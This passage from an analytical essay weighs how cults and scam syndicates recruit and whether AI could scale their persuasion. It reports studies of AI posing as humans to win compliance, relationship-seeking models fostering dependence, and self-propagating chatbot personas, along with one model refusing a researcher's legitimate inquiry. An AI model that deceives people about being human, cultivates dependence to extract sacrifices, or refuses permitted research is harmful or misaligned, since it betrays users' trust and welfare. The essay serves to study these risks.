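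The same followers who had built a reservoir in the desert badly misjudged an election. They had engineers to tell them how to build the dam, and they would have noticed if it leaked. But Sheela surrounded herself with loyal people and treated the county's residents as enemies, so she was unlikely to hear that bringing in busloads of new voters would alarm officials across Oregon.

### The Unification Church and Japanese politicians

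The Unification Church kept its influence in Japan without violence, and for much longer than any of the other groups. It claims about 600,000 Japanese followers, though outside estimates of active members are usually around 100,000 or fewer. Nobody has a reliable count of its full-time workers. Japan was the main source of the worldwide movement's money because followers there gave large sums, often to free dead relatives from suffering in the spirit world.

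The church first gained access to politicians through their shared opposition to communism. In 1968 it founded an anti-communist organisation in Japan with the support of Nobusuke Kishi, a former prime minister. Church members later worked as unpaid campaign volunteers and parliamentary aides, mostly for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955.

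The public learned how far these ties went only after July 2022, when a gunman killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, Kishi's grandson. The gunman's mother had given the church about ¥100 million. He blamed it for ruining his family and believed that Abe had supported it. That September, 179 of the LDP's 379 members of parliament reported some contact with the church or its affiliates. Many of them had only sent a greeting or spoken at a meeting, and fewer than 20 said they had accepted help in a campaign. Politicians had reasons to understate what they owed the church, so the true number may well be higher.

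It is even harder to show that the church changed any policy. It opposed same-sex marriage and wanted to revise the constitution, but so did many conservatives who had no contact with it. Critics have suggested that its connections helped it win official approval to change its name in 2015, after years of refusals. The minister responsible at the time denies intervening.

The Unification Church could not protect itself once its connection to the LDP became embarrassing. The LDP told its politicians to break off relations, and in October 2023 the LDP-led government asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church as a religious corporation. The court agreed in March 2025. The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026) reports that the High Court upheld the order on 4 March 2026, which put it into effect. On 22 June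 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the church's final appeal, with all four justices in agreement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*.

The district court found that the church had taken about ¥20.4 billion from victims over some 40 years. The church objected that about ¥18.6 billion of this came from settlements and only ¥1.8 billion from judgments against it. That is a reasonable point about what courts had proved, but the total also leaves out victims who never complained. The church's estimated assets in 2022 were ¥118.1 billion, almost six times the amount the court counted.

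*La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon* (2026) reports that Japan's Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of the Unification Church. The court held that the church had been systematically involved in unlawful solicitation, that this might well continue, and that no other effective remedy existed. Japanese courts had dissolved two religious corporations before, one of them Aum, but in both cases their leaders were suspected of crimes. This is the first such order based on breaches of civil law. The church loses its legal status and tax privileges, though its followers may still meet and worship. A liquidator will use its assets to compensate victims.

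### What followers could supply and what they could not

| Group | Followers | Full-time members | Money | Skills | Furthest it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 10,000 in Japan in 1995 | More than 1,000 | $7 million on one election | Scientists, engineers, doctors | Two deadly nerve-agent attacks, no seats in parliament |
| Peoples Temple | Probably 3,000–5,000 | About 1,000 in Guyana | More than $10 million left in 1978 | Nurses, teachers, builders, canvassers | The chair of a city housing authority, then 918 deaths |
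| Rajneesh movement in Oregon | Several thousand | Nearly all residents | Enough to build a town | Architects, engineers, lawyers | Control of a village, at least 751 people poisoned |
| Unification Church in Japan | Perhaps 100,000 active | No reliable count | Assets of ¥118.1 billion | Fundraisers, campaign volunteers | Contact with nearly half of the ruling party's members of parliament |

A few thousand followers can give a leader money, unpaid labour and people willing to kill. Very few of them need to be violent. About a dozen people carried out the attacks in Oregon and about a dozen carried out Aum's, while the other followers paid for the buildings and kept the group running. Secrecy was less dependable. It lasted for months or years in both groups, partly because police and health officials did not suspect a religious group, but in Oregon it ended as soon as the leaders quarrelled.

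None of these groups came close to governing a country. Violence did not help them win power, and when they ran in elections they needed the votes of outsiders, who mostly disliked them. The Rajneesh movement had enough votes to defeat 40 villagers but not to win a county of 20,000 people. Peoples Temple and the Unification Church gained more influence by working for politicians who already had their own voters. But those politicians did not depend on the groups, and dropped them once the connection did more harm than good.

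But as Scott Alexander pointed out, people stop calling the most successful leaders cult leaders. The four groups are therefore good evidence that a few thousand devoted followers are not enough by themselves to gain lasting power, but weaker evidence that no such group could ever gain it.

The effect of obedience on competence seems to depend on the task. Aum ran a profitable chain of discount computer shops while its biological programme was failing. A shop manager could see within a week whether the computers were selling, and could change the price without contradicting Asahara. The weapons programmes took years, their results were hard to interpret, and Asahara set the goals himself. Obedience reduced competence most where the leader made the technical decisions and subordinates who knew better could not safely tell him.

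A leader who understood the work, or who let followers criticise his plans without questioning his authority, could have avoided much of this damage. Asahara's followers failed at many things because of how he led them, so their failures are weak evidence of what equally devoted people could do under a more competent leader.

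## Whether success rates are low because people resist or because groups select

Most people who meet high-demand groups never join. They may be people who would refuse any recruiter, or the group may have stopped trying to recruit them. Whether a more capable recruiter could gather far more followers than Asahara did depends on which explanation is right.

### Two groups with the same 4%

Suppose two groups each approach 1,000 people in a year and gain 40 members, a conversion rate of 4%. One group's recruiters spend three months with each of the 1,000, and 4% of them join. The other group's recruiters talk to everyone once, then spend three months with each of the 100 who seem most promising, and 40% of those 100 join.

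In the group that pursued everyone, 960 people refused after three months of attention. In the choosy group, only 60 people refused after three months, while 900 had a single conversation. Whether resistance or selection limits the choosy group's success rate depends on how many of those 900 would have joined after three months of attention.

| Share of the 900 who would join after three months | Extra members | Conversion rate if the group pursued everyone |
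|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4% |
| 1% | 9 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 13% |
| 40% | 360 | 40% |

If none of the 900 people the group dropped would have joined, the recruiters chose perfectly and more recruiters would not help. The group screens people in this case, but its success rate is still low because people resist. If 40% of the 900 would have joined, the recruiters chose no better than chance, and the rate is low because they ran out of time. Dropping people therefore lowers a group's success rate only if some of them would have joined, so it isn't enough to show that groups drop people.

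Some groups select members deliberately. A commune that lives by selling flowers on the street has little use for a man with a bad back and three small children, however keen he is to join. His absence from the group isn't evidence that he resisted recruitment, and a leader who wanted only his money or his vote might recruit him easily.

### What happens to unpromising people

Recruiters certainly choose whom to pursue. Kim's followers looked for converts at other people's religious gatherings, where they would find seekers. Mormons chose which friends to suggest to the missionaries. Fraudsters who build relationships online also drop contacts who seem unlikely to pay.

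Some groups make entry difficult. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, which many Catholic monasteries still follow, requires monks to leave a newcomer knocking at the door for four or five days and then test him for a year. The strict churches Iannaccone describes deter half-hearted people with their rules. In 1976 Bo and Peep, whose UFO group later became Heaven's Gate, announced that they would take no more recruits, and then sent away some followers who seemed weakly committed. But audiences had begun to heckle them by then, and a group that is failing to attract people has a reason to call itself selective.

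None of this shows what the unpromising people would have done with more attention. The best hint comes from the Mormon church, which unintentionally ran a rough experiment when it lowered the minimum age for missionaries in October 2012. The number of missionaries rose by 44% in two years, from about 59,000 to 85,000, but the number of converts a year rose by only 9%, from about 272,000 to 297,000. The extra missionaries were younger, which may have made them less effective, and there were no more friends of members to teach than before. The result suggests that missionaries' time wasn't the main limit on the church's growth, but it doesn't show whether ordinary members' time was.

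The case of the German immigrant's sister is evidence for the other side, since a busier group than Kim's would have given up on her. But Lofland and Stark wrote about her because she joined, and nobody recorded how many people received eleven months of attention and still said no.

### Prisoners who could not walk away

The best evidence for resistance comes from people who received a great deal of attention and still refused. The about 21 guests who left Galanter's workshops after the first two days are good examples, although they were free to go home. The Chinese held some American prisoners in the Korean War for nearly three years and tried to convert them to communism.

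*The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a US Naval War College thesis, reports that 7,190 Americans were captured and 2,730 of them died. *pow mia*, a web page on American prisoners, gives slightly lower figures of 7,140 and 2,701. Both report that 21 men refused to go home, about 0.5% of the survivors.

Defenders of the coercive view correctly reply that far more prisoners collaborated. According to Global Dashboard, a blog that summarises Schein's research, the Chinese often began by getting a man to admit that America had faults. They then had him write and sign a list of them, and later read it to a discussion group or on the radio. The blog quotes Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether.

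| What the prisoner did | How many |
|---|---|
| Refused to go home | 21, about 0.5% of survivors |
| Could have been charged with serious offences against fellow prisoners or the United States | 192, about 4% of those who returned |
| Acted as an informer or propagandist | Nearly a third, according to Wolters |
| Collaborated at some point, often in ways that seemed trivial | Most, according to Schein |

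The captors' success rate was therefore anywhere from 0.5% to more than half, depending on what counts as success. A hungry prisoner who signed a list of America's faults may only have wanted to be fed or left alone. Collaboration shows that the pressure changed prisoners' behavior, but it is much weaker evidence of a change in their beliefs. Nearly all of them went home when they had the choice.

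*Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) gives good reason to doubt another reply, that the captors were bad at converting people. The Chinese Communists had been converting enemies for decades, because they needed soldiers and depended on peasants for food. They treated captured Nationalist troops leniently and won many genuine converts among them. By the 1940s they had a well-practised method, in which members of small groups criticised themselves and one another and argued until everyone supported the official view.

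Methods that had worked on Chinese soldiers suited Americans badly. According to Qu's *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, Chinese officials expected to find fellow proletarians deceived by Wall Street, but many of the prisoners rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them. Declassified Chinese documents indicate that after the middle of 1951 the army largely gave up on converting the Americans and settled for controlling them. Most prisoners therefore underwent months of persuasion rather than years, from an enemy in whose camps more than a third of them died.

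The outcome on the other side of the war is another reason not to treat the 0.5% as a fact about human nature. *Introduction for The Hijacked War* reports that two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China, although only two of them were Taiwanese. The United States ran an indoctrination programme too, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Many of the prisoners had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed them into their own, and anti-communist prisoners beat and threatened men who wanted to go home. How many prisoners changed sides depended heavily on what they would be going back to and on who controlled the camp.

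The American prisoners are good evidence that people with strong loyalties can resist a persuader they dislike, even when they can't escape him. But we can't infer much from them about someone like Ruth, who was lonely and liked the person who approached her.

### When AI systems competed with experts

The ceiling argument also assumes that the best human persuaders would have done far better if that were possible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised).

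In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with either a human or an AI system, without saying which. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and then the person rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most of these persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

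| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

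The AI systems in the first two experiments averaged 13.9 points, while the best of the 275 people tested scored an estimated 9.9. Talent, training and money each seemed to add less and less to human scores, so someone who had seen only those scores might well have put the ceiling at about 10. The best human performance was not the limit in this task, so we can't assume that it is in others. There may still be a limit not far above the AI's score.

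AI also did better with people who started out opposed to the policy, though it still failed to persuade about half of them. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. A busy campaigner would normally skip these people.

### Why the AI systems won

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out whether this explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

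The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate ones did. People hardly noticed inaccuracy. But that result is a correlation between group averages, and the experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell whether length, speed or the claims themselves affected persuasiveness.

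This result partly supports the bottleneck argument. The human experts lost because they could not produce enough in the time, and with equal output they did as well as the machine. But part of their disadvantage came from having to type. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150, and the lectures at Booneville were spoken.

It isn't clear that recruits lack information. In Galanter's study, guests who dropped out late believed about as much as those who joined. An AI that could deliver three times as many arguments would have helped the church persuade guests, which it already did fairly well. It might do much less to recruit a guest with close ties outside the church, such as a boyfriend who expects her home on Sunday.

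### From an opinion to a way of life

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by 7p. Clark reported a gap of 11p, instead of 15p, from the first version of the study, but the AI raised clearly more than the canvassers in both versions.

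Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. It is even weaker evidence about whether people would give up a job and their savings to join a high-demand group, as Ruth did.

The changes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then, neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But a single short conversation is a poor model of recruitment, because groups keep seeing the people they want to recruit. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would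 sustain or increase the effect.

Participants were also paid to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting somebody's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI is only moderately cheaper than traditional methods once the cost of reaching people is included, at $48 to $75 per voter won over compared with $100.

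Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, mainly because its effects outside experiments seem small. This inference has the same weakness as the ceiling argument about cults, because small effects may mean that few people have yet tried very hard. Linch mentions one covert test, in which researchers had AI accounts argue with users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, partly by inventing personal histories. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the audience was already self-selected.

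### How much each explanation can carry

If all 1,000 people Ruth's group approached had come to an event and joined at the same rate as the 100 who did come, 100 would have joined instead of 10. That estimate is probably too high, since the 100 were more interested to begin with. Neglect at the first stage could therefore have cut the success rate by as much as a factor of ten, from 10% to 1%, but even without it, nine in ten people would have refused.

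Barker's real workshop guests also joined at a rate of about 10%. So when groups spend days or weeks trying to recruit someone, as they usually do, resistance has to explain most of the low rate. Selection may explain much of the difference between people who were merely approached and people who came. Many of those who refused probably did so because they had a partner, a job or a sister they didn't want to lose, not necessarily because the arguments failed to persuade them.

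These figures are much weaker evidence about what several years of attention would do, because hardly anybody has received that much. The Mormons succeeded with close to 50% of the people they taught in friends' homes, after friendships that may have lasted years, but those people were also hand-picked.

### An experiment with volunteers

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give full attention to people whom recruiters would normally drop. Doing this for a group that might harm the people it recruits would be wrong, but a charity that needs volunteers for four hours a week could do it openly.

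Suppose 1,600 people come to the charity's open evenings. Its recruiters mark the 400 they would normally pursue. For each of the others, they note whether they would drop the person for seeming unlikely to join or because the charity doesn't need them. Researchers then choose 600 of the remaining 1,200 at random. For three months, a volunteer phones each of these people every week and meets them for coffee now and then, as with the 400. The other 600 get a newsletter.

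A year later, the researchers count who is still volunteering. If the figures are 1% for the newsletter group and 2% for the group with full attention, the recruiters were right to drop these people, and most people don't want to join. If the second figure is 20%, the charity had too few recruiters. With 600 people in each group, even a difference between 1% and 4% would probably not be due to chance. Continuing the calls for a random half of the people who hadn't joined after three months would show whether more time keeps winning people over. Another group could hear from an AI system that identifies itself as an AI.

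Everybody would need to know from the start that the charity was studying how its contact with people affects volunteering, and be able to stop the calls at any time. The volunteers should agree to keep meeting anyone who says no, at least for a while, so that nobody has to join to keep a new friend. Because the charity would neither deceive people nor isolate them, the experiment would measure the effect of attention alone. A group that was equally honest but asked for as much as Ruth's did would probably do worse, because four hours a week is far less than she gave.

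## Whether AI would remove the limits of recruiters' time and leaders' attention

Ruth's classmate and two friends spent about 100 hours with her before she joined. They could not have done the same for every lonely student in the city, but an AI system could, at least by text or voice, and it could continue for years. Whether it would win many more lasting members depends on how people respond to attention that human recruiters had no time to give.

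### What a lasting member costs in hours

If recruiters spend 100 hours on each of 1,000 prospects, the work takes 100,000 hours, or 50 recruiter-years at about 2,000 hours a year. If 4% of the prospects become lasting members, the same share as among Barker's workshop guests, the group gains 40 members, and each takes 1.25 recruiter-years to recruit.

But 4% is too high for people approached at random, because Barker's guests had already agreed to attend a workshop. Suppose only one in 100 people a group approaches would ever agree to attend one, and nobody could win over the rest. The rate would then be 0.04%, and recruiting each lasting member would take 125 recruiter-years. In the table below, $20 an hour is a human recruiter's wage and $0.20 an hour is an invented price for an AI recruiter.

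| | 4% stay | 0.04% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recruiter-years | 50 | 50 |
| Lasting members | 40 | 0.4 |
| Recruiter-years per lasting member | 1.25 | 125 |
| Cost per lasting member at $20 an hour | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Cost per lasting member at $0.20 an hour | $500 | $50,000 |

The cost of a lasting member is the hours spent per prospect times the cost per hour, divided by the share of prospects who stay. Cheap AI labour lowers the cost per hour, so a group can afford to spend more hours on each person. The share who stay rises only if those extra hours win over people who would otherwise have refused. If the share is 0.04% because almost everyone would refuse any recruiter, AI makes each member cheaper to recruit, but 9,996 of every 10,000 prospects still don't stay.

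AI can't reduce the time that prospects have to put in either. Someone who talks to an AI recruiter for an hour a day still needs more than three months to reach 100 hours. The AI could offer 100 hours of conversation to each of a million people at once, but only some of them would accept.

Cheap AI labour would change recruitment most among the people whom human recruiters drop. Suppose recruiters spend an hour with each of 100,000 people, then another 100 hours with each of the 1,000 most promising, of whom 40 stay. That takes 100 recruiter-years. Spending 100 more hours with each of the other 99,000 would take a further 4,950 recruiter-years, which no small group has. An AI costing $0.20 an hour could do it for about $2 million. If one in 1,000 of those people stayed, the group would gain another 99 lasting members and more than triple its intake, but if none did, it would have wasted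 the money.

AI recruiters would help a new group more than an established one. A founder working alone has time for 20 prospects a year and, even if 4% of them become lasting members, gains fewer than one a year. With AI recruiters, the recruitment term in the growth equation would no longer depend on how many hours members could spare.

### Fraud compounds with the same labour problem

In a *romance-baiting scam*, a stranger builds a romantic or friendly relationship with somebody online over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in South-East Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly victims of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader or AI specialist.

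In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. The remaining 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, managed the others and ran the technology. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from a single division, and they identified more than 500 suspected sites.

Operators question targets early about their jobs, families and investments. They drop those who have little money, seldom reply, keep expressing doubts or never warm to them. An AI with time for everyone could keep talking to the doubters and might win some of them over. But the syndicate would still have no reason to pursue people without savings, however trusting they are.

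All 34 of the insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and AI has been getting cheaper. It still matters for high-demand groups, because their members also recruit without pay. Such a group would save little on wages by using AI, but it would gain many hours of work.

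Insiders also said that syndicates always give the final stage, when the victim invests, to their most skilled staff, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. This limits what automation could achieve. If AI took over all the contact and trust-building in the Myanmar division, and the syndicate retrained everyone to do the remaining 13% of the work, the same 300 people could handle about 7.7 times as many victims (100 ÷ 13). To handle more than that, the syndicate would have to hire more people or automate the final stage too.

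### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI system with human operators. Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. Participants believed that both were people, but one was an AI system programmed to write like a person, with short messages, small typing errors and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) did what the AI partner asked and 4 (18%) did what the human partner asked.

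Participants also trusted the AI partner more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said the conversations were "almost addictive". The bottleneck argument predicts something like this, because the AI had more time for each person than a human with other things to do would have. But the researchers did not vary the amount of attention separately, so participants may have just found the AI more pleasant to talk to.

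The compliance figures are uncertain. Of the 32 people who started, 10 withdrew because they lacked the time or the interest. A recruiter also fails to win people who lose interest in a new acquaintance, so it would be fairer to count all 10 as refusals, which lowers the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. The gap is also only six people, and on an exact test it is statistically significant only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI.

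The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, so real operators with months of practice might have done better. The participants had volunteered for a study of how people form relationships online and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. A recruiter normally has to persuade people to give that time, and loses many of them before the first real conversation.

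So the experiment is good evidence that an AI can pass as a friendly stranger for a week, even with the older models Gressel and colleagues used. It is weak evidence about how many people would make a serious sacrifice for such a friend, because installing a free app takes a minute, whereas Ruth gave up her job.

### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, with 3,534 adults in the UK. Of these, 2,028 were assigned to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had one conversation. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

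The researchers created five versions of the model by adjusting its internal calculations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They assigned people to the versions at random, so differences between the groups show the effect of warmth.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Yet those who had the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their sadness grew over the month while their enjoyment fell. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were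 about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found that pattern in 23% of the people who talked to an AI for a month. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two changes had been unrelated. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one more in 11.

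Two results suggest that AI might be limited as a recruiter. The warmest version of the model was less popular and produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, so an AI that copied Booneville's love bombing might put people off. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes, although users clearly noticed it. If knowing a lot about someone makes a friend persuasive, memory should have helped more. But the model was far smaller than the leading ones and users talked to it for only ten minutes a day, so it may have made poor use of the memory.

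The month of conversations did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues also did not test whether the AI could use people's attachment to get something from them. It never asked anyone for money or told them to stop seeing a friend.

A recruiter would gain if the conversations also weakened people's ties to others, since those ties seem to hold people back from joining. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and for now it is stronger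 evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots isolate them.

### How a leader's attention could be copied

Leaders, like recruiters, have limited time. A leader who spends 2,000 hours a year talking to followers one at a time can give 100 followers 20 hours each, but 10,000 followers only 12 minutes each. Large groups therefore rely on lectures, books and deputies. Deputies can quarrel with the leader or build followings of their own, as Sheela's break with Rajneesh showed.

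Playing recordings, like the sermons Nakagawa heard in his cell, takes up none of the leader's time, but a recording can't answer questions or notice that a listener is wavering.

The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026), who studies delusions associated with chatbots, argues that AI could remove this limit. He writes that coercive control has always taken a lot of labour, and one leader can manipulate only so many disciples. With AI, every follower could have a copy of the leader's persona, available day and night. It would remember everything the follower had told it and could alternate affection with criticism, as some cult leaders do. Pollak imagines such a guru telling somebody at 3 a.m. that they are worthless unless they try harder and cut themselves off from their family. He describes all this as speculation.

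Chatbot copies of spiritual teachers already exist. The main example in Pollak's *Spiralware* is The Architect, a chatbot that the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant announced in early 2025 to about 700,000 Instagram followers. It began as a free version of ChatGPT with Grant's own material added, and is now a paid feature on Gaia, a streaming service for spiritual programmes. Grant also leads paid trips to places such as Stonehenge, where participants gather round a phone to consult it. The wellness author Deepak Chopra has a chatbot that answers in his voice.

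Pollak says nobody has systematic data on how people use spiritual chatbots, so it is hard to tell how many use these products seriously. Gaia claims that members sent its AI guides more than two million prompts in 60 days, but if each user sent 20, that would be 100,000 people, many of them merely curious. Pollak describes subscriptions and holidays but no followers who gave up their homes or families, and he thinks many people's experiences with the chatbots may be harmless or valuable.

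A copied persona would solve only part of a leader's problem. Followers may value a leader's attention partly because it is scarce, and may not feel chosen by a persona that anybody can talk to at any hour. The copies could also contradict one another. If one copy told Ruth to leave her job and another told her housemate that jobs were sacred, the two would notice the contradiction when they talked. A leader would also still have to make the group's decisions. Asahara's poor judgement caused much of the damage to Aum's programmes, and copies of him would have spread that judgement to more people.

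Copies would be more useful for finding out what followers think. In Ruth's group, the leader learned from her classmate that she was lonely. Ruth would tell a copied persona herself, and the leader could read a summary of thousands of such conversations. If Zablocki is right that groups put only some members through the full process of confession and criticism, and if the reason is lack of time, a leader with copies could put everyone through it.

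### Followings that formed around chatbots

People have also gathered around chatbots without any human leader. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbots had woken up. Many of these chatbots took names and wrote mystical texts about spirals, flames and mirrors. Lopez (2025) gives the fullest early account in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, based on what she estimates were "hundreds if not thousands" of possible cases, mostly on Reddit.

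In the typical case Lopez describes, the user comes to see the chatbot as a partner, often a romantic one, and posts long manifestos it has written. The user and chatbot then set up a forum or website and share prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried some of these prompts, and about half worked. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and Lopez thought many were fairly benign.

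Users of these chatbots did some of what recruiters do, and some spent most of their time online on the project. But Lopez did not count these users, and the number of posts is a poor guide to how many there were, because chatbots wrote most of the text and sometimes both sides of an exchange between two accounts. She also lists traits that seemed to predict involvement, such as heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Like the early studies of cult converts, this list is weak evidence because it has no comparison group.

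Lopez thinks the personas persuade users to serve the personas' interests. Pollak's explanation assumes less about the chatbots. They have learned from human writing full of myths and science fiction, users bring their own hopes, and each side keeps building on what the other has just written. On either account, no one planned these followings, so they are weak evidence of what a deliberate effort could achieve. They are also weak evidence that the chatbots persuaded people, since many of the users seem to have been looking for something of the kind.

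OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts in the campaign to keep the model, from nine days of that month. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% said people depended on it for work or other practical purposes.

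For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. The most common reason for wanting to keep the model was trust or an emotional relationship, but it appeared in only about 15% of the posts that Wu could interpret. Other users objected that OpenAI had no right to take the model away, or said that no other model wrote as well.

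The 6,270 accounts are a low estimate of how many people cared, since most people who miss a product never post about it. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. That figure leaves out people who wanted GPT-4o but couldn't choose it because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It also includes people who simply preferred the way the model wrote. The number of people devoted to GPT-4o probably lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

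The campaign to keep GPT-4o succeeded in August, but OpenAI retired the model for good on 13 February 2026, even though posting peaked around that time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were rebelling partly because the newer model seemed cold. Some of them grieved, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o asked people to campaign for it, or that they would have made larger sacrifices if it had. An AI that wanted followers could have told them what to do next.

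### What would still limit an AI recruiter

An AI would still need human followers, whose time is limited, to provide the room and company that made it hard for Ruth to leave. A following that exists only on people's phones doesn't need to provide either, but its members can leave by deleting an app. Leaving was almost as easy for people in multi-level marketing, and most of them left.

People may also hold back from a recruiter they know to be a machine. Gressel and colleagues' participants thought they were talking to a person, while Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI. The second group still grew attached, so an AI can matter to people without deceiving them, though most continued to see it as more of a tool than a friend. The two experiments are too different to establish how much knowing that a partner is an AI reduces its influence. A direct test would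 give everyone the same AI partner and tell only a random half that it was an AI.

An AI that pretends to be human can win trust this way but risks losing it later. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified which one. Several had suspected that partner during the week but then accepted an excuse. A follower who learned the truth after two years might feel betrayed enough to leave at once, or might be too invested to believe it.

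Other AI systems could compete with an AI recruiter or warn people about it. Ruth could have asked an assistant on her phone whether the group's claims about families were true, at midnight and without her housemates knowing. It could have been her lone dissenter, as in Asch's experiments. But an assistant that tends to agree with its users might tell her what she wanted to hear, and Lopez found users who had carried their chatbot's persona over to other companies' models, which then continued it. Pollak suggests that so many artificial gurus could appear that none would gain a large following, though he doubts this will happen. If it did, it would protect people from a single powerful leader, but a guru with few followers could still harm them.

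AI companies can train their models to refuse this kind of work. Pollak reports that one recent model refused to help him research spiritual chatbots because it classed the topic as potentially dangerous, but this is a single anecdote and he was a researcher, not a recruiter. The safeguards that Gressel and colleagues tested neither stopped models from posing as people nor detected the scam conversations. Friendly conversation is hard to forbid because most users want it. Refusals also offer little protection when someone can run a model on their own computers and alter it, as Kirk and colleagues did for their research.

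A company can still withdraw a model that many people have become attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A leader whose copied persona ran on that company's service could lose contact with every follower on the same day. This is a weakness compared with a human group, whose house leaders don't all disappear at once. Followers could move the persona to another model, although GPT-4o's supporters often complained that other models were no substitute.

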